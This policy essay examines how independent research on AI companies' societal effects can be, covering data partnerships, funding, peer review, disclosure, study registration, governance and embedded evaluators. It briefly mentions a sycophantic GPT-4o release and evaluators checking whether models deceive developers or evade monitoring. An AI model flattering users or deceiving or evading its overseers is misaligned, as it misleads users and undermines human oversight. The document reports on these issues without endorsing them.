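METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. METR uses Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and found that these estimates correlated with actual times from an earlier study of developers. This correlation is a useful check, but a model could rank tasks correctly and still overestimate how long they all take, which would inflate the estimated savings.

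### How much independence the partners had

The pilot and Meta's election project gave outsiders similar kinds of independence.

| | Meta's 2020 project | Anthropic's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Academics chose the questions, but Meta ruled out new features | Partners chose the questions, but the tool limited them |
| Method | Academics decided, and Meta's staff handled the raw data | Partners wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them |
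| Publication | Academics had the final say, subject to privacy and legal checks | Free to publish, subject to review on four grounds |
| Career | Largely, as Meta did not pay the academics | Largely, though partners may want more data later |
| Data | No | No |

The pilot did best on agenda independence. METR did not need Anthropic to suggest the subject, since it had already tried to answer the question without Anthropic's records. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents*, published in February 2026, a researcher used an AI model to judge 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's own technical staff. The results suggested that these people finished tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code, though the researcher thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

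Anthropic noticed that METR's proposal resembled research by Anthropic's economists, and put the two teams in touch. Anthropic says the contact improved both projects. But if the two teams now reach the same answer, their agreement will be slightly weaker confirmation than if they had never spoken.

The partners had less control over method. They couldn't draw their own sample or read a conversation to see whether Claude had labelled it correctly. Anthropic's staff also decided to drop Oxford's suspect question. They may well have been right, but Anthropic does not say in its appendix what the question was. The public data contain only what the partners received, so readers can check the partners' arithmetic but not Anthropic's removals. The specialists at Imperial could review a sample of removed clusters in future, since they already work with sensitive data.

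Anthropic's publication terms for outside partners are good, and much better than those for its own employees. The agreements explicitly allow partners to publish findings that are inconvenient for the company. Two of the four grounds for review, confidentiality and "research accuracy", could still cause problems. A company can call almost any internal fact confidential, and "research accuracy" could cover a disagreement about what a result means. Anthropic says it used the accuracy ground only for descriptions of the method and the data. If it wrote that limit into future agreements, and let partners publish any of its objections that they rejected, readers would not have to rely on the company's own account.

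The Stanford paper is the only full test of publication independence so far, and its findings are mostly favorable to Anthropic. We will know more when a partner wants to publish something that could drive away the company's customers.

Outside researchers' careers are also not fully independent of Anthropic. The company cannot dismiss a Stanford professor, but it can decide whom to invite next time. It hopes to expand the programme and has asked interested researchers to fill in a form. A group that wants to do a second study therefore has some reason to please Anthropic in the first. Releasing the figures publicly helps, because people who want nothing from Anthropic can analyse them too.

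None of the partners had data independence. Anthropic could have cancelled the runs or withheld more clusters, and it can end the programme at any time. It found the pilot slow and expensive by its usual standards, and could end the programme for those reasons alone.

### Grants and residencies

Companies also fund outside research. In June 2026 Anthropic committed an initial $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). The fund will support trials and evaluations of public policies that the company considers promising. Few details were available at the time, and the article mentions no terms on publication.

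Even if Anthropic never interferes with the results, its money could influence which questions researchers study. A trial of retraining for people who have lost their jobs would be valuable, but it would not show whether Claude caused the job losses. A company could fund a lot of good research on remedies without having its own product examined. Likewise, the wellbeing research grants that Anthropic announced in August could pay for studies of how heavy use of Claude affects people, or for studies of loneliness in general.

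OpenAI lists three economists in residence, from Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School, who join its economic research team part-time and lead their own work. It also lists three doctoral students as visiting researchers. A separate programme, the OpenAI Economic Research Exchange, supports 14 outside researchers or teams in what the company calls "bold, independent inquiry". OpenAI does not state any publication terms in this list.

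The professors can go back to their universities if they fall out with OpenAI. The students are in a weaker position, because a blocked paper could leave them without their best evidence when they apply for jobs. Each of them should have a written right to publish before starting work. OpenAI would still choose whom to support, which allows industrial selection even if the company never interferes with a paper.

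Refusing the money, as the academics in the 2020 project did, avoids part of this problem but limits who can do the research. Those academics could afford to refuse because their universities had money for research assistants and a publicity firm. Michael Wagner pointed out that researchers in many other places could not do the same. If only researchers at rich universities can be independent, they will probably study the problems they see around them, and a company's effects in poorer countries will get less attention.

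A better arrangement would be for several companies to pay into a common fund and let an outside panel choose the projects. The companies could still stop paying, so they should commit several years of funding in advance.

### Access without the company's consent

Researchers can get conversations directly from a company's users instead of from the company. Users can export and donate their conversations, or agree to let others publish them, as WildChat's users did. Researchers can then read the full text, and the company cannot remove a cluster or reject a question.

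METR's February study was a small example of this and shows the main disadvantage. METR had the full transcripts, but they came from seven people who all worked for an organisation that evaluates AI. In the pilot, METR had about 250,000 sessions from ordinary customers but could read none of them. Volunteers may also hold back the conversations that matter most, such as those about an affair or a suicidal thought. Donated data are therefore better for checking how Claude behaves in a conversation than for estimating how often something happens.

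Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to company data. It covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, the company must provide the data. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to do so.

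This takes away much of the company's power to choose its critics. The Commission's 2025 rules also require companies to publish an overview of the data they hold, which should help with the problem Michael Wagner described, where academics had to guess what to ask for. But the company still prepares the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect faults like those in Social Science One's dataset to recur, and a legal right to data is much less useful if nobody can check that the data are complete.

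Article 40 covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates it, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT's search feature is the obvious candidate, because OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025. Late that year, the Commission was considering whether to designate it. Designating only the search feature might exclude conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web, probably including many personal ones. Researchers would also have no right to data about Claude unless the Commission designated it separately.

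To qualify under Article 40, research must also be about "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to elections, public health, children and people's mental wellbeing. A study of whether heavy users of a chatbot become more isolated should qualify. The Act does not list unemployment among these risks, so economists studying whether companies are replacing junior staff with a chatbot would have a harder time using Article 40.

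## Peer review, disclosure and study registration

AI companies publish most of their research on their products' effects without an outside partner. A company that publishes this research on its own website can skip four checks used in academic science. Reviewers read a paper before a journal accepts it, authors declare their interests, ethics boards approve experiments, and in some fields researchers must register a study before they run it.

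### How company research reaches the public

Many company studies first appear on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used it to release *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, an analysis of more than four million Claude conversations. Anthropic (2025) later released a report there on how Claude use varies between countries and US states, and Microsoft's 2025 study of Copilot conversations also appeared there first. OpenAI's economists released their 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT through the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates working papers in economics. OpenAI published its 2026 report on business customers itself.

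None of these five studies had to pass peer review before release, and none of their outlets requires researchers to register a study in advance. A broad survey of usage has no single hypothesis to register, but researchers could still record their categories and cut-offs beforehand.

Readers can easily tell from the listed affiliations which company each study came from, but not how many shares its authors own or who approved the text. Three of Anthropic's co-founders, including its chief executive, are co-authors of the paper by Handa and colleagues, so some of the people with the most to gain from Claude's success helped to write it. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its business report that it had paid the two academic authors.

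Anthropic released data with both of its studies, so outsiders can recalculate the results by occupation or by country. They can't see the conversations behind any of the five studies.

Companies send some of their work to conferences and journals, but perhaps less than they used to. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of papers with industry funding at leading AI conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. They suggest that large companies may be moving to their own publishing channels, and note that OpenAI already publishes mostly through its own. These figures are old and cover all kinds of AI research, so they are weak evidence about societal-impacts teams.

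### What peer reviewers can check

The first of these Anthropic studies shows what a good reviewer could contribute. Handa and colleagues had Claude match each conversation to one of nearly 20,000 work tasks in a US government database. They concluded that Claude helped people do a task themselves in 57% of use, for example by explaining something or improving a draft, and that people largely handed the task over in the other 43%.

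A reviewer could ask whether these two categories make sense and whether the instructions to Claude in the appendices would separate them reliably. They could also point out that a question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone who wants to lose weight. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but if a less careful team had not, a reviewer would probably have caught it.

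A reviewer can't check some of the paper's other claims. Handa and colleagues say that they got very similar results when they matched each conversation to several tasks instead of one. This is reassuring, but a reviewer would have to take it on trust, because nobody can repeat the analysis without the conversations. If the researchers had tried four other methods and left them out, the reviewer wouldn't know. Reviewers also don't see the studies that a company abandons before submission.

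Reviewers have a further problem when a company's own software produces the data. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a critique of research that academics conducted jointly with social media platforms, argues that findings become harder to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own categories and classifiers. Reviewers can't properly judge this reliance if a paper doesn't disclose it. Anthropic discloses that Claude sorts the conversations, so reviewers at least know what to question.

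Reviewers can also miss events during a study. The comparison of Facebook's ordinary and chronological feeds published in *Science* did not mention Meta's 63 emergency measures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the journal's reviewers and editors therefore could not take them into account.

Conference reviewers often know even less about a paper's background. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, reviewers don't see the authors' names, which makes it harder for them to favour famous laboratories. But under NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), authors declare their funding and competing interests only in the final version, after the paper has been accepted. A reviewer may guess that a paper based on millions of Claude conversations came from Anthropic, but would have no declaration to read.

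NeurIPS also keeps a paper away from reviewers who have declared the same employer as one of its authors within the past three years, and it publishes the reviews of accepted papers. Rejected papers stay private unless their authors choose to release them, so outsiders usually can't find out which company studies the conference turned down or why.

### What authors must declare

The rules on competing interests differ most in how they treat shares and access to data. The table compares four sets of rules. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* applies to medical journals. *Competing Interests* is the policy of Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*. The other two are the American Economic Association's (AEA) *Disclosure Policy* and NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement*.

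| Rules | Employment | Shares | Privileged access to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Declare | Declare, including options | State whether authors had access, how much, and whether it continues |
| Springer Nature | Declare jobs held during the research, current jobs and expected ones | Declare, including those of a spouse or child | Not mentioned by name |
| AEA | Declare support of $10,000 or more over three years, and posts as officer or director | Encouraged for direct holdings above $10,000 | Counts as support in kind |
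| NeurIPS | Declare, except an employer listed as the main affiliation | Not mentioned by name | Not mentioned by name |

The NeurIPS exception is partly sensible, because a reader who sees "Anthropic" under an author's name doesn't need a declaration to repeat it. But an author with a few thousand dollars' worth of shares is in a different position from one with millions, and their affiliation doesn't show how much they own.

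The economists have the most useful rule for company research, which is that authors must disclose whether anyone else had the right to review the paper before its release. The AEA's *Disclosure Examples* makes clear that the rule applies even when a company supplied the data and only wants to check that the paper reveals nothing confidential. Under it, the Stanford group in Anthropic's pilot would have to disclose the company's review of its draft, and Anthropic's own staff would presumably have to disclose that they needed approval to publish.

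The AEA also urges economists to follow its disclosure principles outside its journals, including in newspaper columns and testimony to legislators. It can't enforce them on a company website, but an economist at OpenAI or Anthropic could voluntarily add a disclosure statement to a report.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks authors to disclose relevant interests and treats a deliberate failure to do so as misconduct. It also advises them not to sign agreements that interfere with their access to a study's data or their freedom to publish when and where they choose, and editors may ask to see an author's agreement with a sponsor in confidence. Read strictly, the advice on agreements would rule out the terms on which most company researchers work.

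Since January 2026, ICMJE has also said that all authors should be able to review the data behind a study's results, and that agreements for sponsored research should expressly guarantee this access. Editors may ask which authors used it.

AEA's economics journals can publish a paper only if access to the data is "nonexclusive to the authors", according to its *Data and Code Policies and Guidance*. AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* also requires authors to explain how an independent researcher could get the original data, at what cost and how quickly. It would be hard for a study of conversations that only Anthropic's employees can analyse to meet these requirements. A company could come closer to meeting them by letting any qualified researcher apply to run questions on the same sample.

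Declarations depend heavily on the judgement of the people who make them. Springer Nature and the AEA both suggest that authors ask whether an undeclared interest would embarrass them if it became public. This test works well in a field where people find such ties embarrassing. But if half of an author's colleagues have worked with Meta, an old grant from the company may seem too ordinary to mention.

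### Undisclosed ties in social media research

The best evidence on how well disclosure works for technology research comes from social media research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for each author's ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. A tie could be funding from one of these companies, a job there, or a past collaboration with one of its employees.

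A paper counted as having a "disclosable" tie if at least one author had a connection within the journal's own disclosure period, which is five years for *Science*, four for *PNAS* and three for *Nature*.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| An author who worked for a company | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A tie to industry visible anywhere in the paper | 20% |
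| A disclosable tie found in public records | 49% |

More than half of the papers with ties disclosed none of them. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. Disclosure did not clearly improve over time.

Only 21% of individual authors had any ties to the companies, and a small group had long relationships with them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had received money from a company or collaborated with it, counting each company separately. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie.

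Journals also tend to ask these prominent authors to judge other people's work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited papers in the sample, and found ties for 34% of them. None of the papers disclosed an editor's ties. Journals expect editors not to handle papers by their own recent co-authors, but editors with ties had done so in 11% of cases. The researchers found no such case among editors without ties.

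Journals rarely name their reviewers, but 49 of the papers named a total of 82. About 30% of those reviewers had ties recent enough to disclose, though they may have disclosed them to the editors privately.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues then estimated how many papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. They had found a tie through authors or editors for 194 papers. For the other 101, they assumed two anonymous reviewers each, with the same rate of ties as the named ones. The chance that at least one of the two has a tie is about 51% (1 − 0.7²), which adds roughly 52 papers and brings the total to about 83%. Their own statistical model gave 80%, with a range from 74% to 85%. This estimate is the least reliable in the study, because reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't.

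Among the five topics the papers covered, industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which often tests how users respond to false headlines. They were unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm caused by a platform's design. This fits the worry that companies draw attention towards users and away from their products.

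The other three topics, including mental health, had about the expected share of industry ties. If companies mainly used academic ties to steer researchers away from subjects that could hurt them, we might expect a lower share in mental health research, since Meta has faced some of its most expensive lawsuits over mental health. The study compared only topics, so researchers with ties might still have reached less critical conclusions about mental health than those without.

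The 49% figure is easy to misread, partly because the study defines a tie broadly. A professor who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher counts as having a tie for several years, even on a new paper about Twitter that no company funded. Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, and neither Springer Nature nor the AEA lists past co-authorship among the interests that authors must declare. Some authors who declared nothing may therefore have followed the rules as they understood them.

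But public records miss many industry ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public sources had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors. Their method also couldn't detect most shareholdings, consulting work or unrestricted gifts. The study probably overstates how many papers had a serious conflict of interest, while missing some that did.

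The study also cannot establish causation. Companies may make researchers prominent by giving them money and data, or may seek out researchers who are already prominent. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the rest, but better data or better-known authors could also explain that difference.

Bak-Coleman and three colleagues came to the subject with firm views, having argued together three months earlier that industry was already manipulating research on technology. They have not released their data or code, because either would identify the people in the study, so others can't easily check how they classified each tie. They did declare their own ties in unusual detail, including accommodation that Google and Meta paid for at two conferences and a role in a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018. Readers can therefore judge their position better than that of most of the researchers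 they studied.

Research by an AI company's own staff lists their affiliation on the first page, so undisclosed ties are a bigger concern among the people who review it. A journal that receives a paper from Anthropic will look for experts on chatbots, and many of them may have worked with Anthropic or one of its competitors. A reviewer with ties to OpenAI might be too harsh on a favourable study of Claude, or too kind to a finding that would also help ChatGPT. Editors need to know about these ties to choose reviewers sensibly.

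### Ethics review

Universities have ethics boards, known in the United States as institutional review boards, that weigh a study's risks to its participants. Companies often don't need approval from such a board. The best-known example is an experiment on emotions that *PNAS* published in 2014.

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people, showing some of them fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own posts, and the reverse happened in the other group. The effects were tiny, at about one emotional word in every thousand.

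Many people were angry that Facebook had tried to change users' moods without telling them. The company argued that users had agreed to such research by accepting its data policy. Two of the three authors had worked on the study at Cornell University, but Cornell's ethics board did not review the experiment because Facebook had run it for its own purposes and the Cornell researchers had used only the results. *PNAS* then published an expression of concern about consent, but acknowledged that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on human research.

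Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that journals routinely waive ethics approval for industry research, including experiments on emotions and voting. They cite research on X's algorithm in which millions of users were experimented on without their consent or approval from an ethics board. University researchers could not ethically run the same experiments, so nobody independent can repeat them.

AI companies can experiment on their users in the same way, as OpenAI did when it tested its overly flattering version of GPT-4o before release. OpenAI could treat its trial as ordinary product testing, while a university team studying whether flattery makes people more dependent on a chatbot would normally have to submit the plan to an ethics board and explain the risks to volunteers.

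Some publishers do not always require formal ethics approval. NeurIPS lets authors use an informal process, such as a review by colleagues, if their institution has no formal one. The AEA requires authors who collected data on people to state whether a board approved the study and, if not, why. Readers can then at least see when nobody outside the company reviewed the plan.

An ethics board would keep a record of each study it approved. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that requiring approval, perhaps with registration, would help show how much of the research that companies attempt never gets published. Approval wouldn't make a study's conclusions less biased, since the board's job is to protect participants.

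### Registering a study in advance

When researchers register a study, they publish a dated record of what they plan to test and how. Clinical trial registries grew out of concern that published trials gave a misleading picture of the evidence. Journals that publish research on technology usually don't require registration, even for experiments on how a product affects people's health.

A public registry would let readers see which of a company's registered studies had not been published. An entry for a societal-impacts study would need an expected completion date and a later note on whether the researchers had finished or stopped early. If a company had registered 20 studies on wellbeing and published 12, journalists could ask about the other eight by name.

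People must also be able to find the registry. In January 2026, ICMJE added that authors who register a study outside the World Health Organization's approved registries should also register it in one of them. AI research has no agreed list of registries, so a company could register a study where nobody would look for it.

Registration does less to prevent design bias. A company can try several designs in private and register the one that gives the answer it wants. Researchers can also depart from their registered plan, and they often don't disclose it. Readers can compare the paper with the plan, but someone has to make the effort.

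A stricter version, called a registered report, tries to remove the incentive to hide bad results:

1. The researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they have any results.
2. Reviewers assess the plan and can ask for changes.
3. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever it finds.
4. The researchers collect and analyse the data, and reviewers check that they followed the plan.

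This should work well when nobody has seen the data, but a technology company may have seen them years earlier. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that the company could run the analysis privately and then decide whether to invite academics to submit a registered report on the same question.

Suppose a company privately tests 20 features of a chatbot and finds that five of them harm users. It then offers academics data on three of the 15 harmless ones. The academics write honest plans, the journal promises to publish, and all three papers correctly report no harm. If the academics had picked three of the 20 features at random, they would have had a 60% chance of including at least one harmful feature. The company has avoided that risk without interfering in any of the studies.

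A company that doesn't choose the research question can still restrict the data. Meta is working with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes study registration, to give four academic laboratories data about teenagers on Instagram. The project relies on registered reports, but according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the laboratories are not allowed to ask for the specific content that the teenagers saw or shared.

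In Meta's internal research, 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw in their feeds was "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for other teenagers, which suggests that this content matters. The academics may do excellent work on how time spent on Instagram relates to wellbeing, but they can't test what may be the most likely cause of harm. Because the journals have promised to publish, the results will appear as peer-reviewed research despite this gap.

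AI companies can reduce the problem of having already seen their data by registering studies of conversations that have not happened yet. Anthropic, for example, could register a plan on 1 March to study April's conversations, which nobody could have analysed by then. But the company could already have asked the same questions about February's conversations, and unless people's habits change quickly, it would have a good idea of the answers.

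Only someone who can see the company's internal records could rule this out. An independent supervisor could check the log of questions that staff had already asked about similar conversations, confirm that the sample was complete, and list any changes to the model during the study. The outside examiners now embedded at some AI companies might be able to do this if their terms allowed it. The supervisor would not need to design the study or approve its conclusions.

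Registration can also put independent researchers at a disadvantage. They often have to reanalyse old data, and some supporters of registration consider it unsuitable for existing data and also treat unregistered work as less credible. Bagchi and colleagues used an old Facebook dataset to show that emergency measures might have distorted the feed experiment. A journal would be wrong to trust their criticism less than the original study because Meta and its partners had registered a plan, while Bagchi and colleagues had worked with the data available to them.

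### The cost in time

Peer review takes months and sometimes years, and the product may change in that time. Handa and colleagues used conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 and released their paper by March. Later that year, Anthropic reported that the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. If peer review had delayed the first study by those eight months, its readers would have got an outdated picture of how people use Claude.

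Slower research can come too late to be useful. Allcott and colleagues published their experiment on the 2020 election in 2024, when the next presidential campaign was under way. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users and withdrew it within days, long before any journal could have reviewed a study of it.

This is a good reason to publish usage figures before peer review, but not to skip registration or disclosure. Researchers can register a simple study in an afternoon, using a plan they should have written anyway. They can declare their shares and the company's right of approval in a paragraph. Neither would have noticeably delayed any of the five studies from 2025 and 2026.

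Registered reports take longer because the researchers must wait for reviewers before they start. For a month-long trial of one version of a chatbot, the wait could last longer than the trial, and the company might replace the model in the meantime. Registered reports suit longer studies better, such as one testing whether people who use an AI assistant for two years get worse at writing without it. A few months' delay matters little in a study of that length, and the answer will probably still be useful after the model has changed.

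For research that needs to come out quickly, a company could publish first and pay for review afterwards. It could post the paper with its registered plan, ask a journal or an independent panel to choose the reviewers, and publish their reports alongside it, including any criticisms the authors reject. Reviewers would still not see the conversations or the abandoned studies, but readers would get the figures on time and an expert assessment a few months later.

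## Protections inside the company and in law

Anthropic's societal-impacts researchers say that they choose most of their projects and that the company's leaders have never blocked their research. The company granted these freedoms and can withdraw them unless a contract, an outside body or a law stops it.

AI companies do revise their voluntary promises. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, pointed out that its latest safety policy had dropped a unilateral commitment to slow or stop development if the company could not show that the risks were under control. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be reasonable for safety policy in a fast-moving field, but a researcher with an unwelcome result needs a promise that the company can't revise during a dispute.

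### Internal auditors

Internal auditors check their own employer's accounts and controls. Under the profession's standards, the head of internal audit reports to both the board of directors and management. Managers handle everyday matters such as office space and expenses. The board approves the audit plan and budget, and takes part in decisions about the head's appointment, pay and dismissal.

The arrangement mattered at the telephone company WorldCom in 2002. Its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, had begun to examine suspicious accounting entries when the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the work. Sullivan was her manager and was responsible for the entries. Cooper went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead. The company soon announced that it had misreported $3.8 billion of expenses, and the board fired Sullivan.

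For a societal-impacts team, the equivalent would be a committee of directors who don't work for the company. The committee would approve the team's budget and research plan, meet the researchers without managers present, and hear appeals when a manager refused to publish a paper. The company would need the committee's agreement to dismiss the team's leader.

No AI company is publicly known to have given an independent body power over the budget or leadership of its societal-impacts research team. Anthropic comes closest, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust helped develop the Anthropic Institute's research agenda, but the Trust has no announced power over the team's budget or leadership. At OpenAI, the chief economist reports to the executive in charge of global affairs.

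Cooper's example also shows gaps in this protection. Internal audit reports are normally confidential, so a board can read an alarming study and keep it private. The directors may also own shares in the company and worry about their value.

### Statistical agencies

Government statisticians face a similar problem, because their figures can embarrass the politicians they work for. In the United States, agencies that produce the main economic indicators must publish their release dates in advance, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics can't hold back a bad jobs report until after an election. The White House sees the figures shortly before the public does, but has no right to approve them. Britain's Office for National Statistics went further in 2017 and stopped giving ministers its figures early.

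These rules protect the figures better than they protect the people who produce them. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. President Trump ordered the dismissal of its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, so her successors now know that they could lose their jobs over a bad report. The public still got the report on time, which means the Bureau had publication independence even though its commissioner lacked career independence.

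An AI company could adopt the same rules for a few regular measurements, such as the share of relationship advice that is sycophantic or the number of people who show signs of emotional reliance. It would fix the definitions and release dates a year ahead, and executives would see the results when everyone else did. Privacy staff could still check the tables. Anthropic already publishes its Economic Index regularly, so adopting these rules for that series would be a fairly small step. However, neither Anthropic nor its competitors appear to have given up the right to approve such figures in advance.

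Fixed dates would do less to protect one-off studies, because nobody can schedule a discovery like the spam network Anthropic found. A company could also still refuse to start a new series that might embarrass it. The rules mainly stop a company from abandoning or delaying a measurement once the results look bad.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its researchers some indirect protection because the company can justify spending money on research that harms sales. But Delaware law gives directors wide discretion in how they meet their duty to balance shareholders' interests against other people's, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. A user whom Claude has harmed cannot use the duty to make the company publish a study.

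The share offering in November 2026 added public investors, but gave them very little power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the company divides its votes:

| Who holds the shares | What they control |
|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else |
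| Holders of ordinary shares | The remaining 49.9% |
| Strategic partners, mainly Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

Employees other than the co-founders also receive a special class of share, with votes on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters".

Investors who dislike a study therefore can't vote out the directors who allowed it, but they can still sell their shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and Nolan reported nine days later that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. The voting structure doesn't protect employees who own shares from the pressure of a falling share price.

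The co-founders' share has no economic rights, and each of them has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so they can keep control while giving up most of their wealth. Their control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share. Until then, the researchers' freedom depends heavily on these seven people, one of whom, Jack Clark, runs the Anthropic Institute. The team therefore has a powerful protector, but he has as much reason as anyone to want Anthropic to succeed.

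The Trust is the more independent body because its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and its power does not expire. In October, one of its five seats was empty. The other trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Christopher Stubbs, a physicist; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Bernanke at least has long experience at the Federal Reserve, where economists study the institution's own policy.

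But Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The trustees' usual power is to replace directors, which would also be far out of proportion to the delay of one paper.

None of these arrangements gives the researchers rights of their own. The governance summary at the front of the S-1 covers the powers of trustees, founders and shareholders, but includes no guarantee for research. The Anthropic Institute's research agenda is only a list of questions the company hopes to answer. Anthropic could shrink the team, replace Ganguli or start refusing papers without breaking any promise in these documents. The trustees could change this by asking the board to adopt a short charter that managers could not amend alone.

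### Outside examiners

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside examiners work inside Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. On 15 October the company announced that a team from METR had begun this work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also wrote that, to be independent, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, a condition that Anthropic's own researchers could not meet.

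Six METR employees now use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools. The company cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, it can make them redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack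 messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

The table compares the terms for three of the teams.

| Team | Access | What the company can restrict | What the team can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended on it |
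| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, and findings that rest only on conversations with staff | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and tests | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused |

The limit on redactions in Apollo's terms is the most useful provision for anyone drafting a similar agreement. OpenAI can ask for redactions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo must independently confirm anything an employee tells it, or get a formal statement from OpenAI, before publishing it. This protects OpenAI from gossip but also gives it some control over how Apollo can use employees'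 evidence, although Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to provide a statement.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce controls the text of its report and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. This arrangement is similar to the internal auditor's reporting line to the board, and OpenAI has announced nothing like it for its own economists.

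OpenAI can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the public hears about them.

The first big test of redaction came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR thought had several plausible interpretations.

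Even so, the examiners found something outsiders could not have found. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the claim was less certain in the private version of the report, which left open the possibility that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have given readers a better idea of the result.

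A societal-impacts paper could be misleading in the same way, and someone with access to the drafts could find out. This may be the best reason to extend the model beyond safety.

Critics doubt that examiners who depend on a company's invitation can restrain it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are fair objections to calling METR a regulator, and METR also lacks the power to order changes, which bank supervisors have. The objections are weaker against METR as a source of information, since it has published criticism of Anthropic's methods for assessing risk, and the public would notice if the company expelled it.

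### Examining effects on society

All these examiners mainly study safety questions, such as whether a model deceives its developers or evades monitoring. Several things would change if they examined effects on society.

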